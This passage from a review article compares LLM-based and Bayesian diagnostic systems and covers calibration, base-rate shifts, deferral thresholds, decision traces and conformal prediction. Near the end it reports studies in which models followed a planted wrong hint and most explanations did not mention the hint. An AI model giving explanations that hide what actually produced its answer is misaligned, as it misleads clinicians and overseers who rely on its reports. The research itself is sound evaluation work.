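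In 469 cases with most of the clinical information hidden at the start, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering immediately, and 5.7 points more accurate than a version that asked questions without using the probabilities to choose them. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from asking questions, and the rest from choosing them with the probabilities.

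#### Labels in place of numbers

*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) computes probabilities from labels the language model assigns, rather than asking the model for numbers. Before the conversation starts, the model lists the facts to find out, which the paper calls dimensions, and the possible values of each. For a patient with headaches, one dimension is the trigger pattern, which can be acute, chronic or episodic. The model labels each value "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely". It then writes questions with possible answers, and uses the same labels to rate how likely each answer would be given each value. A fixed rule turns the labels into weights, and dividing the weights by their totals gives the priors and likelihoods. Ordinary code then updates the probabilities and chooses which questions to ask.

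Suppose the rule gives "likely" a weight of 3, "neutral" 2 and "unlikely" 1 (illustrative figures, not the paper's). The model labels episodic headaches likely, chronic ones neutral and acute ones unlikely, so the priors are 50%, 33% and 17%. The system then asks whether the patient has clear days between attacks. The model has labelled "yes" likely and "no" unlikely for episodic headaches, the reverse for chronic ones, and both neutral for acute ones. The likelihoods of "yes" are therefore 0.75, 0.25 and 0.50, and a "yes" raises the probability of episodic headaches from 50% to 69%.

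With weights of 9, 3 and 1, the same labels and the same answer give 91%. A clinician can check every step of the arithmetic in either case, but the difference between 69% and 91% comes entirely from the designer's choice of weights, and neither figure is based on counts of patients.

If the patient's reply is vague, the model labels how well it matches each possible answer, and the formula averages the likelihoods accordingly. If the remaining questions can't reduce the uncertainty enough, the model adds new dimensions and the calculation continues with a larger set of possibilities. Echarghaoui and colleagues report 30.5% higher accuracy than the competing methods on iCraft-MD, a benchmark of clinical diagnosis.

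BALAR calculates probabilities for the values of each dimension, not for diagnoses. At the end, a language model reads the conversation and the most probable combination of values, and writes the diagnosis. The system may have calculated a 69% probability of episodic headaches without calculating a probability of migraine.

### The model only turns speech into findings

In MoBayes, Kesmen and colleagues have the language model pass on each answer as an evidence triple of a finding, its value and one of the five fixed weights for how clear the answer was. The model does not supply probabilities or diagnoses during a consultation. Simple pattern matching handles plain answers such as "yes" and "no", and the language model interprets the rest. The language model chooses a verbal label instead of writing the weight itself, because language models are better at ranking things than at giving calibrated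 numbers.

The language model also phrases the questions that the separate Bayesian engine chooses, but it never receives the list. It receives only a low, medium or high rating of the engine's confidence, which affects the model's tone.

#### The stored table

The engine's main table covers 49 diseases and 314 findings from DDxPlus, a public collection of synthetic patient records. Kesmen and colleagues count how often each finding occurs with each disease, scale the counts to 100 and add one to every count. A yes-or-no finding that never occurs with a disease in the records therefore gets a likelihood of about 1%, not zero, so one unexpected answer can make the disease much less probable but can't rule it out permanently.

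Where no records exist, a language model can fill in the table before any patient arrives. Kesmen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each do this for the same 18 diseases. GPT-5.4 listed 160 findings and Gemini listed 89, but only 45 had the same name in both tables. For those 45, the two models' likelihoods were close, differing by 0.07 on average.

The choice of findings mattered more. When the researchers tested each table on patients generated by the other model, the table covered only about half of the patients' findings. Accuracy fell from 70% to 52% with the GPT-5.4 table and from 64% to 42% with the Gemini table.

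How the language model is asked for likelihoods also matters. When Kesmen and colleagues used a fixed verbal scale, most of the likelihoods clustered at a few values and the engine could not distinguish diseases with similar symptoms, so they switched to asking for numbers within suggested ranges. BALAR may have the same problem because its three labels are coarser than most verbal scales.

#### The stopping threshold

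MoBayes gives a diagnosis only if its probability reaches a set threshold, which whoever deploys the system can change without retraining. With one small Gemini model interpreting the answers and no threshold, MoBayes diagnosed all 50 simulated patients and was right for 74% of them. With a threshold of 0.70, it diagnosed 66% of the patients and was right for 88% of those it diagnosed. At 0.95, it diagnosed 58% and was right for 97% of those.

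For the main results, Kesmen and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced accuracy against the share of patients diagnosed. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, this was about 0.20, so the system could commit to a diagnosis with an estimated chance of about 80% of being wrong. They chose the threshold on the same 50 patients used to report the results, which tends to overstate the system's performance.

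Calculating the probabilities explicitly does not make them accurate either. With GPT-5.4-nano and a threshold of 0.95, MoBayes diagnosed 32 of the 50 patients and got 28 right, or 88%. With accurate probabilities, it would have got at least 95% right on average. The sample is small, but overconfidence is an expected result of assuming that findings are independent.

#### Comparison with language models working alone

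On 50 simulated DDxPlus patients, MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano ranked the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases. The much larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, working alone, each did so in 60%. MoBayes cost 1.4 cents per patient, compared with 19.6 cents for GPT-5.4 and 25 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Kesmen and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could replace the engine. They told GPT-5.4-nano to state probabilities for its leading diagnoses and to update them with likelihood ratios after each answer. These instructions are similar to those for Dr. Hypothesis in MAI-DxO. On 100 DDxPlus patients, the prompted model was right 60% of the time, compared with 82% for MoBayes using the same model. With a different patient simulator, the scores were 41% and 81%.

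MoBayes had an advantage in these tests because its table and the test patients came from the same collection of synthetic records. On 100 cases based on medical licensing exam questions, for which a language model had filled in the table, MoBayes scored 70%. The prompt with explicit probabilities scored 63%, an ordinary instruction to reason step by step scored 71%, and one version of MEDDxAgent, a multi-agent system, scored 80%.

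The fairest comparison uses the 18-disease tables, where the large model that filled in the table also worked alone as the doctor. GPT-5.4 alone was right for 72% of 50 patients, and MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4's table was right for 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 70%, and MoBayes with a small Gemini model scored 64%. Kesmen and colleagues conclude that MoBayes does better because of its design, not because it has better information. These results don't support that conclusion for large models, but differences of one and three patients are too small to show that MoBayes is worse. MoBayes did help GPT-5.4-nano, raising its score from 52% to 70%, while the small Gemini model rose only from 62% to 64%.

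The engine made a clearer difference when the simulated patient was distrustful and gave short answers. GPT-5.4-nano alone offered a diagnosis in only 36% of these cases, compared with 96% for MoBayes, whose engine could still add up the evidence from short answers. When they did offer a diagnosis, the two were about equally accurate.

All of these patients were simulated, and every disease they had was on the system's list. Unlike a language model working alone, MoBayes ignores anything the patient says after the opening description that doesn't answer the question it asked. If it asks about a cough and the patient says, "No, but my leg is swollen", the swelling doesn't affect the probabilities. A clinician reading the conversation would see the swelling and might reasonably assume that it did.

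### Which numbers drive the decision

| System | What the language model supplies | What produces the probabilities or ranking | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeDxAgent | Three diagnoses with confidence scores | The model | When to stop, the final diagnosis and, from the tenth turn, the questions |
| MAI-DxO | Three ranked diagnoses | The model | Unclear; the panel discusses the ranking before it acts |
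| MedClarify | Diagnoses, confidence scores and draft questions | A formula that adjusts the model's scores | The choice of question and the ranking |
| BALAR | Dimensions, questions and labels | A formula that uses the labels | The choice of question, and when to stop or add dimensions |
| MoBayes | Findings, with a weight for each answer | Bayes' rule and a stored table | The choice of question, when to stop, and the diagnosis |

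MoBayes has the closest link between the displayed number and the decision. It uses the same probability it shows on the list to choose questions, decide when to stop and determine the diagnosis. If a clinician corrects a finding, she can calculate in advance how all of these will change.

MeDxAgent ends the consultation when the model gives a confidence score of 95%. This score is not a calculated probability, and the model can write it for reasons that no one can trace. With MedClarify, a clinician could check how the formula adjusted the model's scores but not where the scores came from.

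BALAR uses the probabilities it calculates to choose what to ask. The language model writes the diagnosis afterwards and could give one other than the most probable. If the screen showed "migraine, 80%", the 80% would have to come from a further step, such as asking the model how confident it was.

MAI-DxO is harder to classify. The same model writes the ranking, raises the objections and chooses the tests, so it is unclear whether the ranking influences the later steps or the model would order the same tests regardless. An experimenter could check by swapping the first and third diagnoses partway through a case and seeing whether MAI-DxO orders different tests.

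## Whether the stated probabilities are accurate

A system is well calibrated if about 70 of every 100 diagnoses to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident, and if 90 are, it is underconfident.

### Measuring calibration

Most studies summarize calibration with one of two scores, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right diagnosis counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group the diagnoses into bands of stated probability, such as 80–90%, and measure the gap between each band's average probability and the share of its diagnoses that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of diagnoses in each band.

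Suppose tool A makes ten diagnoses. It gives five of them a probability of 90%, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 60%, and two of those are right. The stated probabilities are therefore 10 and 20 percentage points higher than the shares of correct diagnoses, and averaging these gaps gives an ECE of 0.15. For the Brier score, the four right diagnoses at 90% add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the two right ones add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total of 2.25, divided by ten, gives a Brier score of 0.225.

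Tools B and C also get six out of ten diagnoses right. B gives every diagnosis a probability of 60%. C gives 96% to its six right diagnoses and 92% to its four wrong ones.

| Tool | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. B has a perfect ECE, but its probabilities don't help a doctor tell which diagnoses to doubt. C's probabilities separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones perfectly, so a doctor who knew to use 94% as the cutoff would catch every error, but one who took the percentages at face value would trust all ten diagnoses.

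The order of diagnoses on one patient's list can also be right while the percentages are wrong. MedClarify's temperature scaling, for example, changes the percentages but not their order, so the figures before and after scaling can't both be calibrated.

### Confidence that language models state

Some recent models state fairly accurate probabilities on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.060 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, although with 100 questions per specialty some of that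 difference may be chance. A model that is right every time at 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to interpret that value as at least one confidently wrong answer in ten.

Diagnostic cases are a closer test. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 915 difficult published cases, each with four possible diagnoses. The model's confidence in the diagnosis it chose averaged 90.8%, and it was right in 82.4% of cases. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026), the same model chose among 5 to 18 candidates in each of 52 cases. Its confidence averaged 81.4%, and it was right in 76.9% of cases. Overconfidence of 8.4 and 4.5 points is modest, but in both studies the model was given a list that always included the right diagnosis.

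Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option it receives and writes no text. On Spanish exam questions in rheumatology, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 or lower. On the 52 rheumatology cases, the average probability for its answers was 66%, but it was right half the time.

Averages also hide the difficult cases, where a warning of low confidence would help most. In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025), stated confidence stayed about level as the questions got harder and accuracy fell. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) describes much the same pattern, with the models' confidence in their first diagnosis barely changing even for cases that left the dermatologists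 uncertain. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was underconfident overall, but where signs of Alzheimer-type disease and depression conflicted, it was right in four of nine trials at an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are too few to establish a rate, but a doctor would want the stated confidence to fall in cases like this.

Training may make the stated probabilities more accurate. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) reports a method that cut high-confidence wrong answers from 17.4% to 3.1% of all answers, in 50 cases run five times each. With the method, about 18% of high-confidence answers were still wrong.

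### Token probabilities and repeated runs

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the question is multiple choice, software can read the probability of the letter the model chose instead of prompting the model for a confidence score. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures in nine models on about 2,500 American medical licensing exam questions. Stated confidence was typically 90 or more out of 100, whether the answer was right or wrong. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better in all nine models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.87 for token probabilities and 0.70 for stated confidence.

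The advantage disappeared on hospital records. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked two older open models whether each of 660 real inpatients had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. Both kinds of confidence had an average AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. The token probabilities all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, whichever patient was being assessed. The ECE for sepsis was only 0.07 because 43% of patients had it, which is not far from those probabilities. As with tool B's perfect score, this low error doesn't show that the models could tell which patients had the condition. For heart failure, which 11% had, the ECE was 0.21 or more. A conventional statistical model trained on the same hospital's data did better on all three conditions.

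Token probabilities also work better for a single multiple-choice letter than for an open list of diagnoses. In an open list, a model may split a high probability for one diagnosis between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

Another approach is to run the same case many times and use the share of runs that agree as the measure of confidence. In *SemioLLM* (2024), a study of epilepsy, this was among the best-calibrated methods. But agreement measures consistency, and a model can make the same mistake every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found leading models of 2024 and early 2025 overconfident by this measure too. GPT-6 Sol gave 12 wrong answers on the 52 rheumatology cases but changed its answer in only six cases over three runs, so all three runs would have agreed on at least half of the wrong answers.

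### Unfamiliar patients and missing diagnoses

In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange of King's College London describes a related failure. He and his colleagues would see a model make a fluent recommendation for a patient whose context was outside its training, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. This is a remark from an interview, not a measurement. The group's remedy is BODHI, a framework set out in *Beyond overconfidence* that pushes models to hedge and ask for context. On written cases, it raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model's percentages became more accurate. *Beyond overconfidence* also recommends that systems recognise when a patient differs from their training data.

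*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 500 exam questions. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly, with an average confidence of 80.9%. The researchers then replaced each correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option in 19.2% of cases, and its average confidence fell only to 69.1%. The option's wording makes this result look somewhat worse than it is, because the questions still contained enough information to find the answer, and the accurate reply would have been "none of these".

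The models' confidence hardly changed when Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that details might be missing. The researchers count this as another failure, but there was little reason for confidence to drop, because all the details were still there and the models' accuracy hardly changed either.

The rheumatology study avoids the wording problem. In 18 further cases, none of the candidates was the right diagnosis, yet six of the nine model set-ups still gave at least one wrong candidate a probability of 90% or more. When Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in those 18 cases. A model that does not detect when the right diagnosis is missing from the list has the same weakness as the Bayesian programs with their closed lists, even though it has no fixed table of diseases.

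### Clinicians' own estimates

Doctors are not well calibrated either. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them physicians. Each estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel drew reference ranges for these probabilities from published research. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) later gave GPT-4 the same cases, 100 times each.

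| Case | Reference range | Clinicians' median | GPT-4's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Pneumonia, after positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Pneumonia, after negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 25% |
| Breast cancer, after positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Blocked heart arteries, after positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary infection, after positive culture in a man without pain or difficulty urinating | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |

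The clinicians' errors came mostly from their initial estimate, which was far too high. A negative chest X-ray has a likelihood ratio of about 0.33, which lowers a probability of 80% to 57%, so their median answer of 50% was a reasonable update from that estimate. The errors would have affected treatment, since 72.5% of the clinicians would have given antibiotics after the negative X-ray. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports overestimates in all six scenarios shown to 414 doctors in Istanbul.

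GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after negative results, partly because estimates from 100 runs of one model vary less than those from 553 people. After positive results, its estimates were much more accurate than the clinicians' for breast cancer but less accurate for the urine culture, apparently because the question suggested an infection. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with OpenAI's o1-preview in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. o1-preview's estimates were similar to GPT-4's except for the stress test, where they were closer to the reference range.

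Both models are now old, but the 2026 tests of GPT-6 Sol don't replace these results because they used published cases. Each published case has one answer, often a rare disease, because journals print unusual cases. Morgan and colleagues instead asked how many ordinary patients with a given story have the disease. A model can be well calibrated on published cases and still greatly overestimate the probability of a rare disease in a family doctor's patients.

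### When the disease is rarer than the system assumes

Suppose a hospital builds a tool using data from a group of patients, 20% of whom have a certain disease, and the tool is perfectly calibrated there. A family practice where 5% of patients have the disease then starts using the tool, and it shows a 60% probability of the disease for one patient.

At the hospital, the odds of disease before any findings are 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5, so the patient's findings must have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6. In the family practice, the odds before any findings are 0.05 to 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of about 0.316, or a probability of about 24%.

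Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose 60% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it have these findings. Among 1,000 hospital patients, 120 of the 200 with the disease and 80 of the 800 without it have the findings, so 120 of the 200 patients with the findings, or 60%, have the disease. Among 1,000 patients at the practice, 30 of the 50 with the disease and 95 of the 950 without it have the findings, so 30 of the 125 patients with the findings, or 24%, have the disease.

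The tool still ranks patients correctly by their risk of this disease, so a test of ranking alone would miss the problem. When the list includes several diseases, their order can also be wrong, because some may be rarer at the practice than at the hospital while others are not. The correction also assumes that the findings are as common in each group as they were at the hospital, but patients who see a family doctor early in an illness may not have developed them yet.

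Someone can replace the priors in a program that stores them in a table, but a language model has no such table, and nobody can apply the correction above without knowing what disease rate the model's 60% is based on. Clinicians often neglect the disease rate as well. Morgan and colleagues asked about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. The median estimate of the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease was 95%. The right answer is 2%, since about 50 healthy people test positive for every person who has the disease.

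### Deferring uncertain cases

A system can also hand a case to a clinician when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the system keeps, and selective accuracy is the share of those it gets right. MoBayes's stopping threshold also trades coverage against selective accuracy.

With a 90% probability threshold, GPT-6 Sol kept 23 of the 52 rheumatology cases and diagnosed all 23 correctly. It would also have been right in 17 of the 29 cases it deferred. With so few cases, the true accuracy above the threshold could be as low as 86%. It kept 71.1% of the 915 published cases and diagnosed 91.1% of those correctly, so about 58 wrong diagnoses would have passed without review.

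The same confidence threshold can give very different results with different models. On 1,373 exam questions, 52.9% of Jev's answers met the 90% threshold, and 93.4% of those were right. For GPT-6 Sol, 93.2% met it, and 85.9% of those were right. Jev was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.063 against 0.146. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho raised GPT-6 Sol's threshold until it kept about as many answers as Jev, 94.2% of the answers it kept were right. When deciding which cases to defer, a hospital can therefore make up for inflated percentages by choosing a higher threshold, as long as right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. It has to choose the threshold using separate cases from the same kind of patients. No threshold works if confidence hardly varies, which is why the skin-image study advises against deferring cases this way. Changing the threshold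 also doesn't correct the percentage shown on the screen, so a clinician who reads that percentage still depends on the model being well calibrated.

### Sets of diagnoses instead of single probabilities

With conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores into sets, the reader doesn't have to trust any one percentage. The developer takes, say, 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and looks up the probability the system gave to each patient's true diagnosis. If the tenth-lowest of these probabilities is 10%, the system shows every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10% for each new patient. For the 19-year-old with abdominal pain and a raised white cell count, the set would contain appendicitis at 75% and non-specific pain at 14%, but not cholecystitis at 8%.

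As long as new patients come from the same population as the past ones, the set of diagnoses will include the true one at least 90% of the time on average, even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated. Poor probabilities make the sets larger, though, and a set of nine diagnoses may include the true one but be of little use. The guarantee can fail at a practice with different disease rates, and a set can't include a disease the system never considered.

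The 90% is also an average over all patients. If 5% of them have one dangerous disease, the sets could leave it out every time and still be right for 95% of patients. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each disease, but that requires enough confirmed cases of each one, and rare diseases have too few.

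## Following the list as evidence arrives

A doctor may not know how the system reached a probability, even if it is well calibrated. If the screen gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 96%, she may want to know what the figure was an hour ago, which result raised it, and which tests the system did not select. To find out, she needs a trace, the stored record of the list at each step.

### What a trace has to store

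At each step, a usable trace records the whole list with its probabilities, the finding that had just arrived, and the options the system did not take. Without those options, a reviewer can see that the system ordered an abdominal scan but not whether a chest scan was a close second. The trace also needs to include the exact information the system had at that point so that someone can rerun the step.

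If a Bayesian engine produced the list, the trace can also record how much each finding changed the odds. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. For the woman with the swollen leg, the odds of embolism to pneumonia began at 1 to 3, which is −1.6 in base-2 logarithms. The swelling, with a likelihood ratio of 8, adds 3.0. The negative D-dimer, with a ratio of 0.1, subtracts 3.3. The total is −1.9, or odds of about 0.27 to 1. Each finding contributes the same amount whichever came first.

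Changes in percentage points are easier to read, but they depend on the order in which findings arrive. The leg swelling raised the probability of embolism from 10% to 47%, a gain of 37 points. If the laboratory had reported the D-dimer first, the probability would have fallen to 1%, and the swelling would then have raised it only to 7%, a gain of 6 points. A trace that shows only percentage points would make the same swelling look about six times as important when it comes first as when it comes second.

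Language models and similar systems have no stored likelihoods, so someone has to remove a finding and run the model again to see what it contributed. This test can miss the contribution of overlapping findings. If the swollen leg and the tender calf carry the same information, removing only one may not change the output, even though removing both would.

### Decision2Care

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system designed around a log of its decisions. It works through a patient's hospital record without writing any text. At each step, a model answers multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions by giving a probability for every option, and a separate program applies fixed rules to the answers. For example, the program carries out the most probable action, and it orders a blood test if the model gives at least a 50% probability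 that the patient needs it now. The log records every question, the information available at the time, all the probabilities and the rule. A whole work-up takes a median of 2.2 seconds, so a reviewer can rerun it quickly.

The researchers tested Decision2Care on 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, each for one of 12 diseases. Its final diagnosis was correct in 86.5% of cases. MIRA-v2, a system whose language model writes out its reasoning and orders, scored between 86.1% and 91.7% depending on the model, and took more than 90 seconds per case. Decision2Care's accuracy varied widely by disease, from 100% for meningitis to 42.9% for subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), but only nine patients had meningitis and only seven had subarachnoid haemorrhage. For appendicitis, the largest group, its accuracy was 99.9%.

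After each result, the main model, Jev, reads the updated record and produces a new set of probabilities. It doesn't calculate them with Bayes' rule by multiplying a prior by a likelihood, and nothing guarantees that it counts each finding exactly once. In the calibration tests, Jev did much better on exam questions than on rheumatology cases.

#### The patient with an embolism

One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after an operation to remove the gallbladder. Based on the history alone, the model gave cholecystitis a probability of 0.89 and pulmonary embolism 0.05. The patient no longer had a gallbladder, but the history mentioned cholecystitis as the reason for the operation. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest. The system reached the correct diagnosis in all five runs.

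The chest scan therefore multiplied the model's odds of embolism by about 29. That figure describes only how the model's estimate changed for this patient's record. The model did not calculate it from stored likelihoods that a doctor could dispute.

This trace is also unusually clear. Bao and colleagues chose their examples from work-ups that began with the wrong disease ranked first and switched to the right one after a guideline-recommended test, and they favoured large switches. In 63% of all runs, no single step raised the probability of the true disease by 0.20 or more.

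Across all patients, the true disease was first on the list in 71.4% of runs on the history alone and in 93.3% after the work-up. In an average run, the evidence changed the leading diagnosis from wrong to right in about 124 patients and from right to wrong in four. The short list of options raised both percentages, because the model chose among the 12 diseases and "other", and every patient had one of the 12.

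#### A list that did not steer the work-up

The researchers produced these lists after the runs finished, by asking an extra question about the saved record of each step. During the work-up, the controlling program acted on the answers to a different question, about what to do next. The final diagnosis came from a third series of questions, which narrowed down the codes in the International Classification of Diseases.

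The system's final diagnosis can differ from the top disease on its list. The list had the right disease first in 93.3% of runs, but the final diagnosis was right in only 86.5%, so in at least 6.8% of all runs the list was right and the final diagnosis was wrong. Many of these were probably cholecystitis cases, because the most common error in those cases was to code gallstones without inflammation. To find out why the system ordered a scan, a clinician should look at the probabilities of the possible actions, which are also in the log, instead of the list of diseases.

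### Removing the evidence

Bao and colleagues tested which evidence the diagnoses depended on by rebuilding each patient's final record without one source of information and having the model diagnose the patient again.

| Evidence removed | Patients who had it | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | 24.4 |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | 16.4 |
| Lipase and amylase (blood tests for pancreatitis) | 152 | 9.9 |
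| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis patients only | 37 | 54.1 |

Removing the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less. The examination may still have been useful. A scan report can make an earlier examination finding redundant, even if the examination was the reason for ordering the scan. The rerun started from the finished record, so it could not detect whether the examination had led to the scan.

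The pancreatitis result is more convincing. Guidelines base that diagnosis partly on lipase and amylase, and removing any other source left accuracy in those patients unchanged. The trace was consistent with this, as these two tests raised the probability of pancreatitis by an average of 0.42 when the researchers added them separately.

Bao and colleagues also repeated entire work-ups with altered records. Accuracy fell to 59.4% when they withheld the history and to 22.2% when they replaced the decisive results with normal ones.

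### Deferred cases and four confident errors

After each work-up, the model gave the probability that its diagnosis was correct. With a threshold of 0.70, Decision2Care kept 269 of the 546 patients (49.3%) and deferred the rest to a clinician. It had correctly diagnosed 98.5% of the patients it kept. Of these, 130 had appendicitis, which it almost never missed, and its accuracy for the others was 97.1%. It had also correctly diagnosed 210 of the 277 patients it deferred, so clinicians would have reviewed about three correct diagnoses for every wrong one.

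When the decisive results were replaced with normal ones, the system kept only 4.2% of patients, as it should when the evidence is misleading. But about one in six of the diagnoses it kept was wrong.

In the original run, four wrong diagnoses passed the threshold, all in patients with gallbladder, bile duct or related pancreatic disease. In each trace, Bao and colleagues identified the imaging report after which confidence rose most, from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. When they removed that report, the model gave the correct diagnosis in three of the four cases. This is stronger evidence that the report caused the error than the rise in confidence alone, because some report will always have the largest rise.

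The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. An ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the system diagnosed acute cholecystitis without ordering lipase or amylase. Adding the patient's lipase result did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician. A reviewer could find the missing test only because the trace recorded which tests the system had and hadn't ordered.

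One of the three corrected errors may not have been an error. A CT report from the day after surgeons removed the patient's gallbladder described bleeding into the abdomen, and the system gave that bleeding as its diagnosis. The hospital had recorded the cholecystitis that led to the operation. Removing the report hid a real complication from the system, and its answer then matched the hospital's diagnosis.

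Bao and colleagues tested the confidence score only for how well it separated right diagnoses from wrong ones. They state that a hospital would have to check the score's calibration and choose a threshold for its own patients. The system reads the radiologist's report, not the scan, so the report's wording and any mistakes in it carry over into the system's diagnoses. The researchers knew which four diagnoses to investigate, whereas a doctor on duty would have had 269 confident diagnoses and no sign of which were wrong. The study used old records, and they leave it to future trials to test how clinicians use the trace and whether it changes their decisions.

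### Whether a written explanation gives the real reasons

Systems such as MeDxAgent print a short reason beside each diagnosis instead of a record of probabilities. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It can be medically sound without being faithful, because a model may reach the right diagnosis from one clue and then write a textbook justification that cites others. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that asking a model to explain itself is not enough to get a faithful explanation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that researchers can use a checklist to verify what an explanation contains but not why the model gave its answer, so they have to change something and observe the effect.

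*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model answered and explained its reasoning step by step. The researchers then blanked out the part of the question that corresponded to one step and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

In a second test, the researchers added a hint to the question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did. This test is better evidence of unfaithful explanations than the first, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer and could check whether the model mentioned it.

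The results of removing information are harder to interpret. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions, then removed the concepts one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. The researchers take this difference as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

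A simpler explanation is that a typical case of appendicitis remains appendicitis after someone deletes the fever, because the other findings are enough. A doctor would keep the diagnosis too, even if the fever had been one of the reasons for it. But a model that is close to guessing may change its answer after any edit. Bolla and colleagues also found that answers changed most often after a removal for models and questions where the answer already varied between identical runs, so some of the changes were probably due to chance.

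It is also unclear what Bolla and colleagues removed from the case in their printed example. Three of the five concepts changed the answer when removed, but two of those, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, were conclusions the model had drawn and were not among the newborn's listed findings. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures only how sensitive the answer is to an edit, not the model's internal process.

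Counting how often the answer changes also discards most of the information. If deleting a finding lowers the probability of embolism from 0.96 to 0.60, the finding mattered a lot, even though embolism still ranks first. A reviewer can measure that drop if the system returns a probability for every diagnosis, but with a written explanation alone, the reviewer sees only that the answer stayed the same.

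### What clinicians have done with traces

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, had clinicians review traces from ACTMED, a system that recommends tests for one suspected disease at a time. A language model first estimates the probability that the patient has the disease. For every available test, it then makes up several plausible results and estimates the probability again as if each were real. A formula measures how far each imagined result would move the estimate from *p* to a new value *q*:

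shift = *q* × log(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

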